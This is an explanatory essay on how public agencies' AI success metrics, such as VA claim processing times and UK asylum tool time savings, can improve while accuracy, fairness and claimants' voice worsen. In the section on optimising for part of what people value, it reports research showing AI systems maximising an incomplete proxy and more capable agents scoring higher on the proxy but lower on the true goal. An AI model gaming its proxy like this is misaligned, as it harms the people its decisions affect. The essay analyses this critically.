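# When deployers' success metrics diverge from what affected publics value

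## Success metrics, proxies and the people affected

Public bodies use AI and other automated systems to gather evidence, sort cases and sometimes issue decisions on matters such as benefits, licences and court claims. They tend to judge those systems by figures they already track: how long a case takes, how many cases are waiting and what each one costs. The people whose cases are being decided want quick answers too, but they also want the right answer, from someone who considered what they sent in, and some reason to rely on it. These two sets of concerns often align. When they don't, the figures can improve while the service gets worse for some of the people who depend on it.

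Disability claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) are a current example. VA pays monthly compensation to former service members for illness or injury connected to their service. In June 2026, as the American Legion (2026), a veterans' organisation, reported, the department announced that it had cut processing times "nearly in half", from an average of 141.5 days in January 2025 to 78.6 at the end of May 2026. By September the average was 75.6 days, according to Higham, in *Are Veterans Better or Worse Off After 2 Years of Trump?*

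Paul Rushing, an Army veteran, was one of the people whose claims VA decided in that period. He had a stroke at 54 and a pulmonary embolism, and he attributes his illness to toxic chemicals at the base where he served. VA refused the claim. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the department wrote that a doctor had found no connection with his service, although his doctor had never evaluated that question. The department also referred to medical problems he didn't have, and Rushing concluded that the text came from another veteran's letter. He had reason to ask whether the decision was right and whether anyone had read his file, and the 78.6-day average doesn't measure either.

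### Who sees what

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or tool. VA's main tool for claims, Automated Decision Support, is part of a $485 million contract with IBM, according to The War Horse, a news outlet covering the military and veterans. The software searches a veteran's records and summarises the evidence on a single sheet. A developer can test how well its software finds a document, and it wants to keep its contract, but it may never hear from a claimant.

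VA is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on real cases. It has the widest view because it holds the dates, volumes, error samples and appeals. It also answers to Congress for the backlog.

Operators are the staff who work with the tool, in this case the claims processors who decide what a veteran receives. They see individual files and can notice when the summary sheet lacks something. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss." He said he got through more claims with it but often had to find what it had missed. Operators benefit from less searching, but they are also under pressure to complete claims. VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025, and one employee described to Katz the guilt of feeling they had not done a good job for that day's veterans.

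Affected people are those whose cases, money or rights the system's output bears on, whether or not they use the system. They stand to gain or lose the most, but they see little beyond the date and the letter. They know their own history, which is how Rushing could spot the wrong conditions, but they usually cannot see where a claim has stalled or how it compares with anyone else's. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, its April 2026 testimony to Congress, the Veterans of Foreign Wars complained that VA does not publish that level of detail, which leaves representatives "hoping that our clients trust the explanation".

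Taxpayers and the wider public fund these programs but see mostly published averages. They lose when an agency pays ineligible people or fails eligible ones. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* checked whether automated decisions had correctly granted benefits to survivors and listed about $2.7 million in questioned costs, or spending the auditors challenged.

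### Why speed matters to claimants

Delay harms the person who waits, even if the agency later pays arrears, because rent falls due in the meantime. Chip, a Vietnam veteran of about 80 who spoke to The War Horse under a nickname, received a decision on a supplemental claim within a month and a half, and it raised his monthly payment by $2,000. At the January 2025 average, he would have waited about three months longer.

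Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) point out in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, a piece from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, that a nurse whose licence arrives three weeks late loses three weeks' wages. Wisconsin used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences. It issued 35% more of them in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, with an estimated $54 million in extra wages. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, but the wages benefit the applicants rather than the licensing office. The Social Security Administration (2026), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, reports that its own improvements saved the public nearly 40 million hours of waiting. Disability applicants still wait 266 days for a hearing, though the wait has fallen by more than 90 days.

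Faster decisions don't have to be less careful. Paul Shute, who formerly directed benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that making the decision is one of the quickest parts of a claim, and that most of the time is spent assembling and understanding the evidence. If software finds records faster and raters read them as closely as before, claimants get a shorter average wait and lose nothing. The agency could reach the same average by having raters read less, but claimants may be worse off later as a result.

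### From a value to a target

An operational indicator is a figure that a deployer tracks to run its service, such as processing time, backlog or cost per case. It becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, when someone treats it as evidence that the service is good. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs' web page *Putting Veterans First* lists a 46% fall in processing time as one of the ways VA puts veterans first.

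Social scientists have terms for that step. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use "construct" for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. People measure a construct by assuming that it is linked to things they can observe, and a mismatch between the construct and those things can cause harm. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of this and gives the example of using past salary to measure an employee's quality. An employer who ranks people that way lets existing gender and racial pay gaps affect its judgment of who is good at the job.

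Processing time goes through the same stages.

| Stage | Processing time as the example | What can drop out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value | People should not be left without income or an answer while the state decides | |
| Concept | How long a claimant waits for what the law entitles them to | The strain of not knowing where a claim stands |
| Measure | Average days from claim to decision | Time spent contesting a wrong refusal; the longest individual waits |
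| Target | 30 to 40 days for every claim, the goal VA's secretary gave in April 2026 | Effort on whatever the target does not count |

John Cordle, a Navy veteran whom The War Horse also interviewed, filed a claim in 2022 for sleep apnoea and restless legs. He received three denials before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved the claim after a review late in 2025. The approval added $1,400 to his monthly benefit. He waited more than three years by the concept in the table, but each denial would count as a completed decision under the measure.

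Katz reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", a stage between a first decision and the appeals board, doubled after January 2025. This is weak evidence that decisions got worse, because more decisions lead to more challenges even if their quality stays the same, and Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that the share of decisions appealed had stayed at around 11%. But the headline average leaves out the veterans still waiting for these reviews.

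The top row of the table depends on someone knowing what people value. Elicitation is any structured way of finding this out. One way is to ask people directly, though their stated priorities may differ from what their behaviour suggests. In scenario experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a decision and compare the ratings. In conjoint experiments, people choose between options that differ in several features, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature counts. When people's values conflict, someone also has to decide how much each person's or group's values count, which is called weighting.

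### Fairness, error and trust

A benefits system can refuse a claim from someone who is entitled to it, which is a false rejection, or pay someone who is not. An accuracy rate can combine these errors, even though claimants bear the first and taxpayers the second. Sidhu and Merluzzi argue that a system that catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed, however good its fraud figures are. Taken literally, this standard would fail every large benefits system, because all of them wrongly refuse some people, so the practical questions are how many people are wrongly refused and who they are.

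Outcome fairness is fairness in what an agency decides, including whether its errors fall more on some groups than on others. Overall accuracy rates can hide large differences between groups. An office that is right in 94% of cases might be right in 96% of cases for nine-tenths of its claimants and in 76% for the remaining tenth.

Procedural fairness is fairness in how an agency reaches a decision. Much of what researchers know about it comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. His *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) analyses telephone interviews with 652 people, drawn from a random sample of Chicago residents, who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven judgements contributed independently to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to put one's case, the quality of the decision,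 the chance to have errors corrected, and the absence of bias. People therefore meant much more than politeness by a fair process, since they also considered decision quality and error correction. The study relies on people's own accounts of human officials in one city, and it is an open question how far its findings apply to a benefits office where software comes between officials and claimants.

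*Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a later paper by Tyler and a co-author, uses a shorter list. It divides procedural fairness into fair decision making, made up of voice and neutrality, and fair personal treatment, made up of respect and trust. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision, and it helps only if people believe that the authority sincerely considered what they said. A refusal that discusses another person's illnesses fails on voice even if the claim was weak. Neutrality means that the authority applies its rules consistently and explains how. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trust here means believing that the decision maker is honest and trying to do right by the people they deal with.

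In some settings, people also have a legal right to be heard. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must notify veterans before reducing their benefits and give them time to submit evidence. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had closed claims prematurely in both 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, and recommended standardised notices.

Why people want a voice is less settled. In a literature review, MacCoun (2005) compares an instrumental explanation, in which people want control over the process because it helps them get a better result, with relational ones, in which being heard confirms their standing in the group. An automated system that reliably picks up every relevant document might satisfy someone with the instrumental motive, but it is harder to see how it would satisfy someone who wants an official to take them seriously.

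Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves it. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* reports that public acceptance of courts depends partly on whether they find the truth and punish justly, but most strongly on whether people judge them to be trustworthy and concerned. Those judgements can be mistaken, because a considerate letter may raise trust in an office that makes many errors, and people may distrust a careful office that has a poor reputation. A deployer that adds a trust survey to its dashboard is therefore adding another proxy, since the survey measures trust and not trustworthiness.

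### Three ways of diverging

An indicator can fail to reflect what affected people value because it omits something they value, measures it badly, or measures it for the wrong people. These problems have different remedies.

Processing time does not measure whether VA decides claims correctly, and counting days more precisely will not change that. The measure lacks content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, defines as capturing all relevant aspects of the thing in question. Correctness needs a separate indicator, and VA already publishes accuracy rates alongside its processing figures. Neither figure covers whether claimants felt heard.

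VA may also be measuring accuracy badly. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) describes a hearing at which Devlin gave the accuracy rate as over 94%, and Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this was the rate per medical issue and that the rate per whole claim was 83.31%. The two figures are compatible, since if errors struck issues independently, a claim with three issues would be entirely right 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83%, of the time. Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended the rate per issue, saying that it locates problems, whereas under the other rate "if you get one wrong, the whole thing is wrong". That is a sound reason for a manager deciding where to retrain staff. A claimant is more likely to care whether the whole decision was right, and about one claim in six contained an error, though some of these errors were no doubt minor.

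VA's reported error rate also depends on which errors it checks for. Lisa Van Haeren of the inspector general's office told Katz that VA checks decisions against a limited list, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law, and "we find a higher error rate". VA answers that it draws a statistically sound random sample. Both can be right, because random sampling doesn't catch errors that the checklist leaves out. If the checklist stayed the same, the rise in error-free claims from about 79% in 2024 to 83% is probably real, even if both figures are too high.

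*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports a less favourable count, and VA employees interviewed for it blamed the automated tool for mistakes. According to Higham, its central figures are that reviews found some 66,000 errors in fiscal year 2021 and about 329,000, roughly five times as many, in 2026. These are totals, not rates, and 2026 was a record year for claims. They also do not separate human errors from automated ones, and VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes any. The two series conflict less than they seem to, because VA's own accuracy rate per issue has also fallen since early 2022, from close to 97% to 90%, before recovering to 94%. Some observers attribute that drop to the 10,000 new processors VA had to train.

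An indicator can also be accurate but measure the wrong people. Hours saved by caseworkers measure a benefit to caseworkers, and Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, finds that British evaluations in the justice system mostly capture the experience of operators. The problem is subtler when the figures cover only those who stay in the process. Sidhu and Merluzzi note that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Average processing times leave these people out. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told The War Horse that most veterans are reluctant to apply and that a wrongful denial "feels like a kick in the groin". A veteran who gives up at that point files no appeal. A steady appeal rate of 11% is therefore consistent with sound decisions by VA, but also with more of the people it wrongly refused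 giving up.

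## Why an indicator can improve while unmeasured values get worse

An indicator that leaves out part of what claimants value does little damage until managers, staff or software start working to improve it.

### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) proposed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the number will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

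Campbell's police example includes both kinds of harm, to the figure and to the work it measures. Some American jurisdictions judged their police on clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the figure unreliable. Campbell also cites Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he hadn't committed. Here the pressure for a better figure damaged criminal justice itself. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

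Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had in mind Britain after 1971, when, by his account, the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and had trouble running it. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he said he first made the remark as a humorous aside at a 1975 conference in Sydney, after noticing that relationships had broken down most badly for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets. Most people now repeat a version that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Marilyn Strathern, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

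Goodhart's law is about a number that no longer tracks what it used to track. Campbell made the stronger claim that the activity behind the number would get worse too.

### Four ways for the link to break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. They use G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it.

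In the regressional variant, M equals G plus noise. Suppose a ministry ranks its benefit offices by processing time and copies the methods of the fastest one. That office is probably well run, but probably also lucky, perhaps because it received a batch of simple claims. If luck and management quality are normally distributed and vary equally across offices, good management accounts for about five days of a 10-day lead over the average office. Copying the office's methods still helps, but only by about half its lead. This variant exaggerates gains but does not turn them into losses.

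In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, an indicator can improve while unmeasured values get worse. The measure and the goal move together over the range that people have observed, but the relationship changes beyond it. An office that takes 140 days per claim can save a lot of time by reducing how long files wait for records. Once that slack is gone, further cuts have to come from the time spent reading the files. The VA secretary's goal of 30 to 40 days may or may not lie beyond that point, and the agency's experience between 141 and 76 days can't show whether it does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can come suddenly and with little warning.

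In the causal variant, someone improves the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Offices that decide claims correctly get fewer calls from people trying to fix mistakes, so short phone queues tend to accompany good decisions. If an agency installs a chatbot to absorb the calls, the queues shrink but the decisions stay the same. Callers may be glad of the quick answer, but queue length no longer indicates whether claims are decided correctly.

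The adversarial variant involves people with goals of their own. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When managers instead rated staff by the number of people they placed in work, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the jobseekers who most needed help.

### When only part of the job is measured

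This can happen even when staff aren't cynical. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' scores in tests of basic skills, but who is also supposed to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. A claims processor who has to both close cases and read the evidence carefully is in a similar position.

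Suppose the processor divides the day between closing cases and reading them carefully. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, not on how they are divided. Up to a point, say seven hours a day, the processor works willingly for a fixed wage. The employer can count closed cases but can't observe reading. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for closing cases.

Without a bonus, the processor has no financial reason to prefer either task and will split the seven hours however the employer asks. Any bonus makes an hour of closing cases pay more than an hour of reading for the same effort, so the processor spends all seven hours closing cases. A larger bonus may add an eighth hour of work, but that hour also goes into closing cases. If a decision made without any reading is worthless, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can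 be best even when the employer has a good measure of output and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

They also cover cases where the two tasks compete less directly. The best bonus is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more closing, and B₂ is the value of a little more reading. C₂₂ is how fast reading gets harder as the processor does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder reading gets when the processor does more closing. If the tasks are equally valuable and compete fully for the same hours, the expression is zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be if reading had no value. Software that organises files so they are quicker both to close and to read might have that effect.

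In the model, reading stops completely only if the processor doesn't care which task gets done. The VA employee who felt guilty about rushed work did care, and would be slower to give up reading than the model implies. Many public offices also pay salaries without bonuses, but quotas and performance ratings can push employees toward measured work as a bonus would when time is short.

### Optimising for part of what people value

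Software has no such scruples unless someone builds them in. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the economists' framework to AI and adds the problem that nobody can write down a complete and correct objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete objective.

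In their model, a person values several attributes of the world. More of each is always better, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The person gives the machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy. If the machine ever settles into a stable state, every attribute outside the proxy will have fallen to its minimum, because as long as any of an omitted attribute remains, the machine can trade it for a little more of one that the proxy includes.

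"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Total value is the sum of four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The same arithmetic can describe a hypothetical claims office whose proxy covers speed and low cost, and whose omitted attributes can't fall below zero.

| Stage | Speed | Low cost | Accuracy | Being heard | Proxy | Total value |
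|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because a slow and expensive office gains more from speed than it loses in accuracy. Total value then falls and ends up below where it started. A manager who watched only the proxy could not tell whether total value was rising or falling.

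Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. First, for any level of value, the set of achievable states at least that good must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually does more harm than good, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine optimizes it.

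The theorem doesn't specify when "eventually" is, so an agency that stops early, or that a court stops, may never reach the bad part of the curve. The model also has only one person, with fixed values, and the paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. The model therefore doesn't show what an office should do when claimants and taxpayers want different things.

It also holds resources fixed, whereas a good tool expands what an office can do. Every attribute could then improve, but only if someone directs the gains to all of them. If the limit in the example doubled from 100 to 200, an office that pursued only speed and low cost would reach a total of 20, the same total the balanced office reached under the original limit.

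Some experimental evidence supports the worry that stronger optimisation makes this worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable AI agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective than less capable ones.

### Testing what a measure captures

These models assume that someone knows which values a measure covers, but in practice an office has to find out. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach set out ways to test it, and they treat it as a matter of degree that has to be argued for with evidence.

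They begin with reliability, which means that a measure gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefit failed this test. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so would get less benefit. The developers could have caught the problem by shifting the start date and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

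Jacobs and Wallach then describe seven aspects of validity. Applied to a claims office's accuracy rate, they might lead to these checks.

| Aspect | A check on the accuracy rate |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the offices? |
| Content | Does the checklist cover every kind of error that matters? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with a sound independent audit? |
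| Discriminant | Do the scores mostly reflect something else, such as how simple an office's claims are? |
| Predictive | Do offices with low scores lose more appeals? |
| Hypothesis | Do scores improve where theory says they should, for example after better training? |
| Consequential | What happens to claimants and staff because the office uses the score? |

A measure can look plausible and still fail more demanding checks. Some US healthcare providers use software to pick patients for extra support, and many of the models involved use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, since sicker people tend to cost more. But Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Cost also reflected access to care, so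 people who had struggled to get treatment appeared to need less help. Comparing the model with another one based on cost would not have revealed this flaw, because both would share it.

Fairness is harder to test because people disagree about what it is. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, and 800 people in group A are entitled to benefits but only 500 in group B are. The office wrongly refuses 10% of entitled people in each group and wrongly pays 10% of the rest, so by that standard it treats the groups equally. But 80 of the 260 refusals it sends to group A are wrong (31%), compared with 50 of the 500 it sends to group B (10%). A refusal is therefore about three times as likely to be wrong if it goes to someone in group A.

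Critics of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, objected that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups. Researchers later proved that no such tool can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a disagreement about values that people argued in mathematical terms, which made it hard for those most affected to take part. They want anyone who measures fairness to state which understanding of fairness they are using.

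Such testing is still uncommon for AI. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. It cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents don't support the productivity claims people base on them.

### An invented example with 1,000 claims

An office that decides 1,000 claims might adopt a tool that cuts staff time from 60 minutes per claim to 40 but raises false rejections from 10% of all claims to 12%. Staff would save about 333 hours, but the office would wrongly refuse 120 people instead of 100.

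Suppose all 20 of the extra people appeal, and each appeal takes 20 hours of work, counting the time of the claimant, any representative and the appeal staff. The appeals then take 400 hours, 67 more than the tool saved. The office can still truthfully report that it has cut time per claim by a third.

The tool saves time overall if the staff hours it saves per claim exceed the hours it adds in appeals. The added hours per claim equal the rise in the false rejection rate, times the share of wrongly rejected people who appeal, times the hours per appeal. Here the tool saves 0.33 hours per claim and adds 0.02 × 1 × 20 = 0.40 hours, so it loses time overall. It would break even if an appeal took 16.7 hours, if false rejections rose by 1.67 percentage points, or if staff saved 24 minutes per claim.

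| What changes | Hours saved on decisions | Extra hours on appeals | Net hours | Extra people wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 333 | 400 | −67 | 20 |
| Time per claim falls to 30 minutes | 500 | 400 | +100 | 20 |
| An appeal takes 10 hours | 333 | 200 | +133 | 20 |
| False rejections rise only to 11% | 333 | 200 | +133 | 10 |
| Only half of the extra people appeal | 333 | 200 | +133 | 20 |
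| Staff spend 100 hours rechecking refusals, and false rejections return to 10% | 233 | 0 | +233 | 0 |

Three rows give the same net saving of 133 hours, but claimants would care which one happened. When only half the people appeal, the saving comes from ten people who were entitled to money and gave up. Measured in hours, the tool looks better the more it discourages people from appealing. Rechecking refusals gives the best result in the table, though this depends on the invented assumption that 100 hours is enough to catch the extra errors.

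Counting hours of work also leaves out the benefit of a quicker answer. If the office uses the saved time on its backlog, the 1,000 staff hours that used to cover 1,000 claims now cover 1,500. Suppose this shortens the wait by 10 days for each of 1,000 claimants, and that a wrongly refused person waits an extra year for a successful appeal. Claimants save 10,000 days of waiting in total and lose 7,300. By that count, the tool is worth having if it cuts the average wait by more than 7.3 days. But the count makes ten days for each of 36 people roughly equal to a year for one person, which someone who can't pay the rent for that year probably wouldn't accept.

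### When a simple indicator is good enough

Agencies have good reasons to like simple indicators. Processing time is cheap to collect because each claim has a start and end date, and a minister and a critic should arrive at the same number. Claimants also care about it directly. Measuring respectful treatment requires a survey, and people can dispute its wording or who answered. Campbell expected that once governments used opinion surveys to judge local services, political groups would campaign to influence the replies. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also defends metrics as useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and attributes the distortion to naive use.

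This defence works best when the indicator covers what the service most lacks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that improving a proxy improves total value if the proxy contains the attributes that yield the most value per unit of resource, the machine wastes nothing, and the changes are small. At the start of their example, as adapted to the claims office, an extra unit of resource adds seven times as much value when used for speed as when used for accuracy, so a speed target is a sensible choice. By the middle of the example that advantage has gone, and managers would need to have noticed. A speed target therefore suits an office with a terrible backlog and careful staff, but perhaps not for long if the target works.

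Keeping the omitted values from falling also helps. If the machine can leave them unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when nobody can list everything that matters. An office can at least protect the things it knows about, for instance by having independent reviewers recheck a sample of refusals and slowing down if false rejections rise. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Staff who gather records could then have a speed target, while those who decide claims would not.

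An indicator's usefulness depends largely on how heavily people rely on it. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value when scores became the goal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator exposed the practice. Campbell wanted governments to build in such independent scrutiny. He also favoured using several imperfect indicators together, but noted that another researcher, Ridgway, doubted this would solve the problem.

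The size of the worst errors matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how extreme the gaps between measure and goal can get. If a hasty decision sets someone back a week at most, an office can push fairly hard to cut processing time. In disability benefits, a few hasty refusals can cost sick people years of income, and those losses will barely show in an average that improves for everyone else.

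## What official evaluations of government AI measure

An evaluation that follows the people whose cases an AI tool affects can show whether the tool causes serious errors that an average would hide. In a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, the Cambridge researcher Sargeant found that published evaluations in Britain's justice system have mostly followed staff instead.

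### Seven evaluations for 45 tools

In January 2026 Sargeant searched academic and legal databases for studies of AI in administrative, civil and family justice. Sargeant also read all 125 entries in the government's public register of algorithmic tools and followed up references and suggestions from contacts. Sargeant excluded papers that argued for or against AI without offering evidence. Of 1,722 records, 157 studies passed the screening, and 48 of those were about the UK.

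The review also maps 45 tools that public bodies, charities and companies were using or developing, of which 27 were live. Only seven of the 45 had a public evaluation, and more than four in five of the live tools had none. Sargeant could see only published material, and some departments may have assessed their tools privately. One database returned more than 125,000 results and Sargeant screened the first 100, so the review may have missed a study or two, but probably not a whole body of research on claimants.

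Six of the seven evaluated tools are for staff. The seventh is a Swansea University chatbot that gives legal information about children's rights.

| Tool for staff | Evaluator | Main measures | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Home Office tools for asylum casework | Home Office | Staff time, staff confidence, a sample of decisions | 23 and 37 minutes saved per case |
| Caddy, which drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice | A government AI unit that helped to develop it | Time per answer, advisers' confidence, quality of drafts | An answer in about 4 minutes, half the time an adviser needs to type one |
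| Magic Notes, which writes up social care meetings | A firm that the vendor commissioned | Staff estimates of time saved | About 7 hours a week |
| Document review software in the business courts | An academic | Lawyers' opinions | 85% said it did not save costs |
| Witness statement assistant at Hertfordshire police | Academics | Call and report times | No reduction |

The Caddy trial came closest to measuring a result for the person seeking help. Advisers with the tool were more than one and a half times as likely to report that they had resolved the client's issue. But this measure relied on the advisers' own judgment. They may count an issue as resolved when the answer was confident but wrong, and the error may not emerge until the landlord or the benefits office replies. The government unit has published headline figures without the sample size or the methods.

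Of the 48 UK studies, 31 are mainly about efficiency and six are mainly about the experiences of people with legal problems. Sargeant found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose legal matters went through them.

Part of the reason is that staff can easily log their time, while it is much harder to establish whether a claimant got the right result. Court records show what a judge decided, which isn't always what the claimant was entitled to. These difficulties don't explain why evaluators rarely asked claimants anything.

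### The Home Office asylum pilots

The Home Office decides who may stay in the UK as a refugee. An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, and the caseworker must also read official guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. The department tried out a tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the guidance. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

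The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not.

| | Interview summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
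| Survey replies used | 26 (43% of those asked) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with caseworkers | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Based on the percentages, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summariser and 49 with it. The difference is large, but caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices because they were available, not because they were typical. The Home Office also doesn't say it assigned caseworkers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from which caseworkers were in each group. This is less of a concern for the search tool, because its two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

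In the survey of the summariser's users, 77% agreed that it helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six of the 26 people who replied.

For the search tool, 79% of respondents were confident that it represented the guidance accurately and 5% were not. Nobody reports having checked its answers against the guidance during the pilot. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, objects that the department seems to have measured confidence instead of accuracy. The objection is fair, since a caseworker who trusted a wrong answer would count in the tool's favour.

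The Home Office said the technology could save "up to an hour per case" when it announced the wider rollout, according to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), which publishes immigration law news. That matches the sum of 23 and 37 minutes, but the two pilots took place in different offices, and neither measured what happens when one caseworker uses both tools.

The evaluators asked six questions: whether the tools affected productivity, affected decision quality, had unintended consequences, provided the necessary information, and saved money, and how the users, who were caseworkers, felt about them. They collected logs, surveys and interviews from staff but nothing from applicants. The question about money went unanswered because the department concluded that it needed a larger sample and the costs of full deployment.

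### What the quality check could detect

The pilots included one check that did not depend on caseworkers' opinions. Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group through the department's usual quality assurance system. They upheld similar proportions in both groups and attributed none of the failures in the summariser pilot to the tool. This is reasonable evidence that the tools did not cause a large drop in quality.

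A smaller drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The Home Office doesn't report how many decisions reviewers checked or what proportions they upheld. If they had checked all 429 cases in the summariser pilot, and the true proportion of sound decisions was 90% in both groups, chance alone could have produced a gap of up to about seven percentage points. So a tool that spoiled one decision in 20 might have passed. The real sample was presumably smaller, which would allow an even larger gap by chance.

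The check also covered a safer version of the summariser than the one caseworkers use now. Before the pilot's caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead as usual. The similar quality scores are therefore for decisions made with screened summaries. The 23 minutes come from caseworkers' logs and so presumably leave out the specialists' time.

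The evaluators also could not establish whether errors fell more heavily on some applicants. In the summariser pilot, they found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test all the other characteristics. They did not report whether refused applicants later won on appeal, which would have provided a check on decision quality from outside the department.

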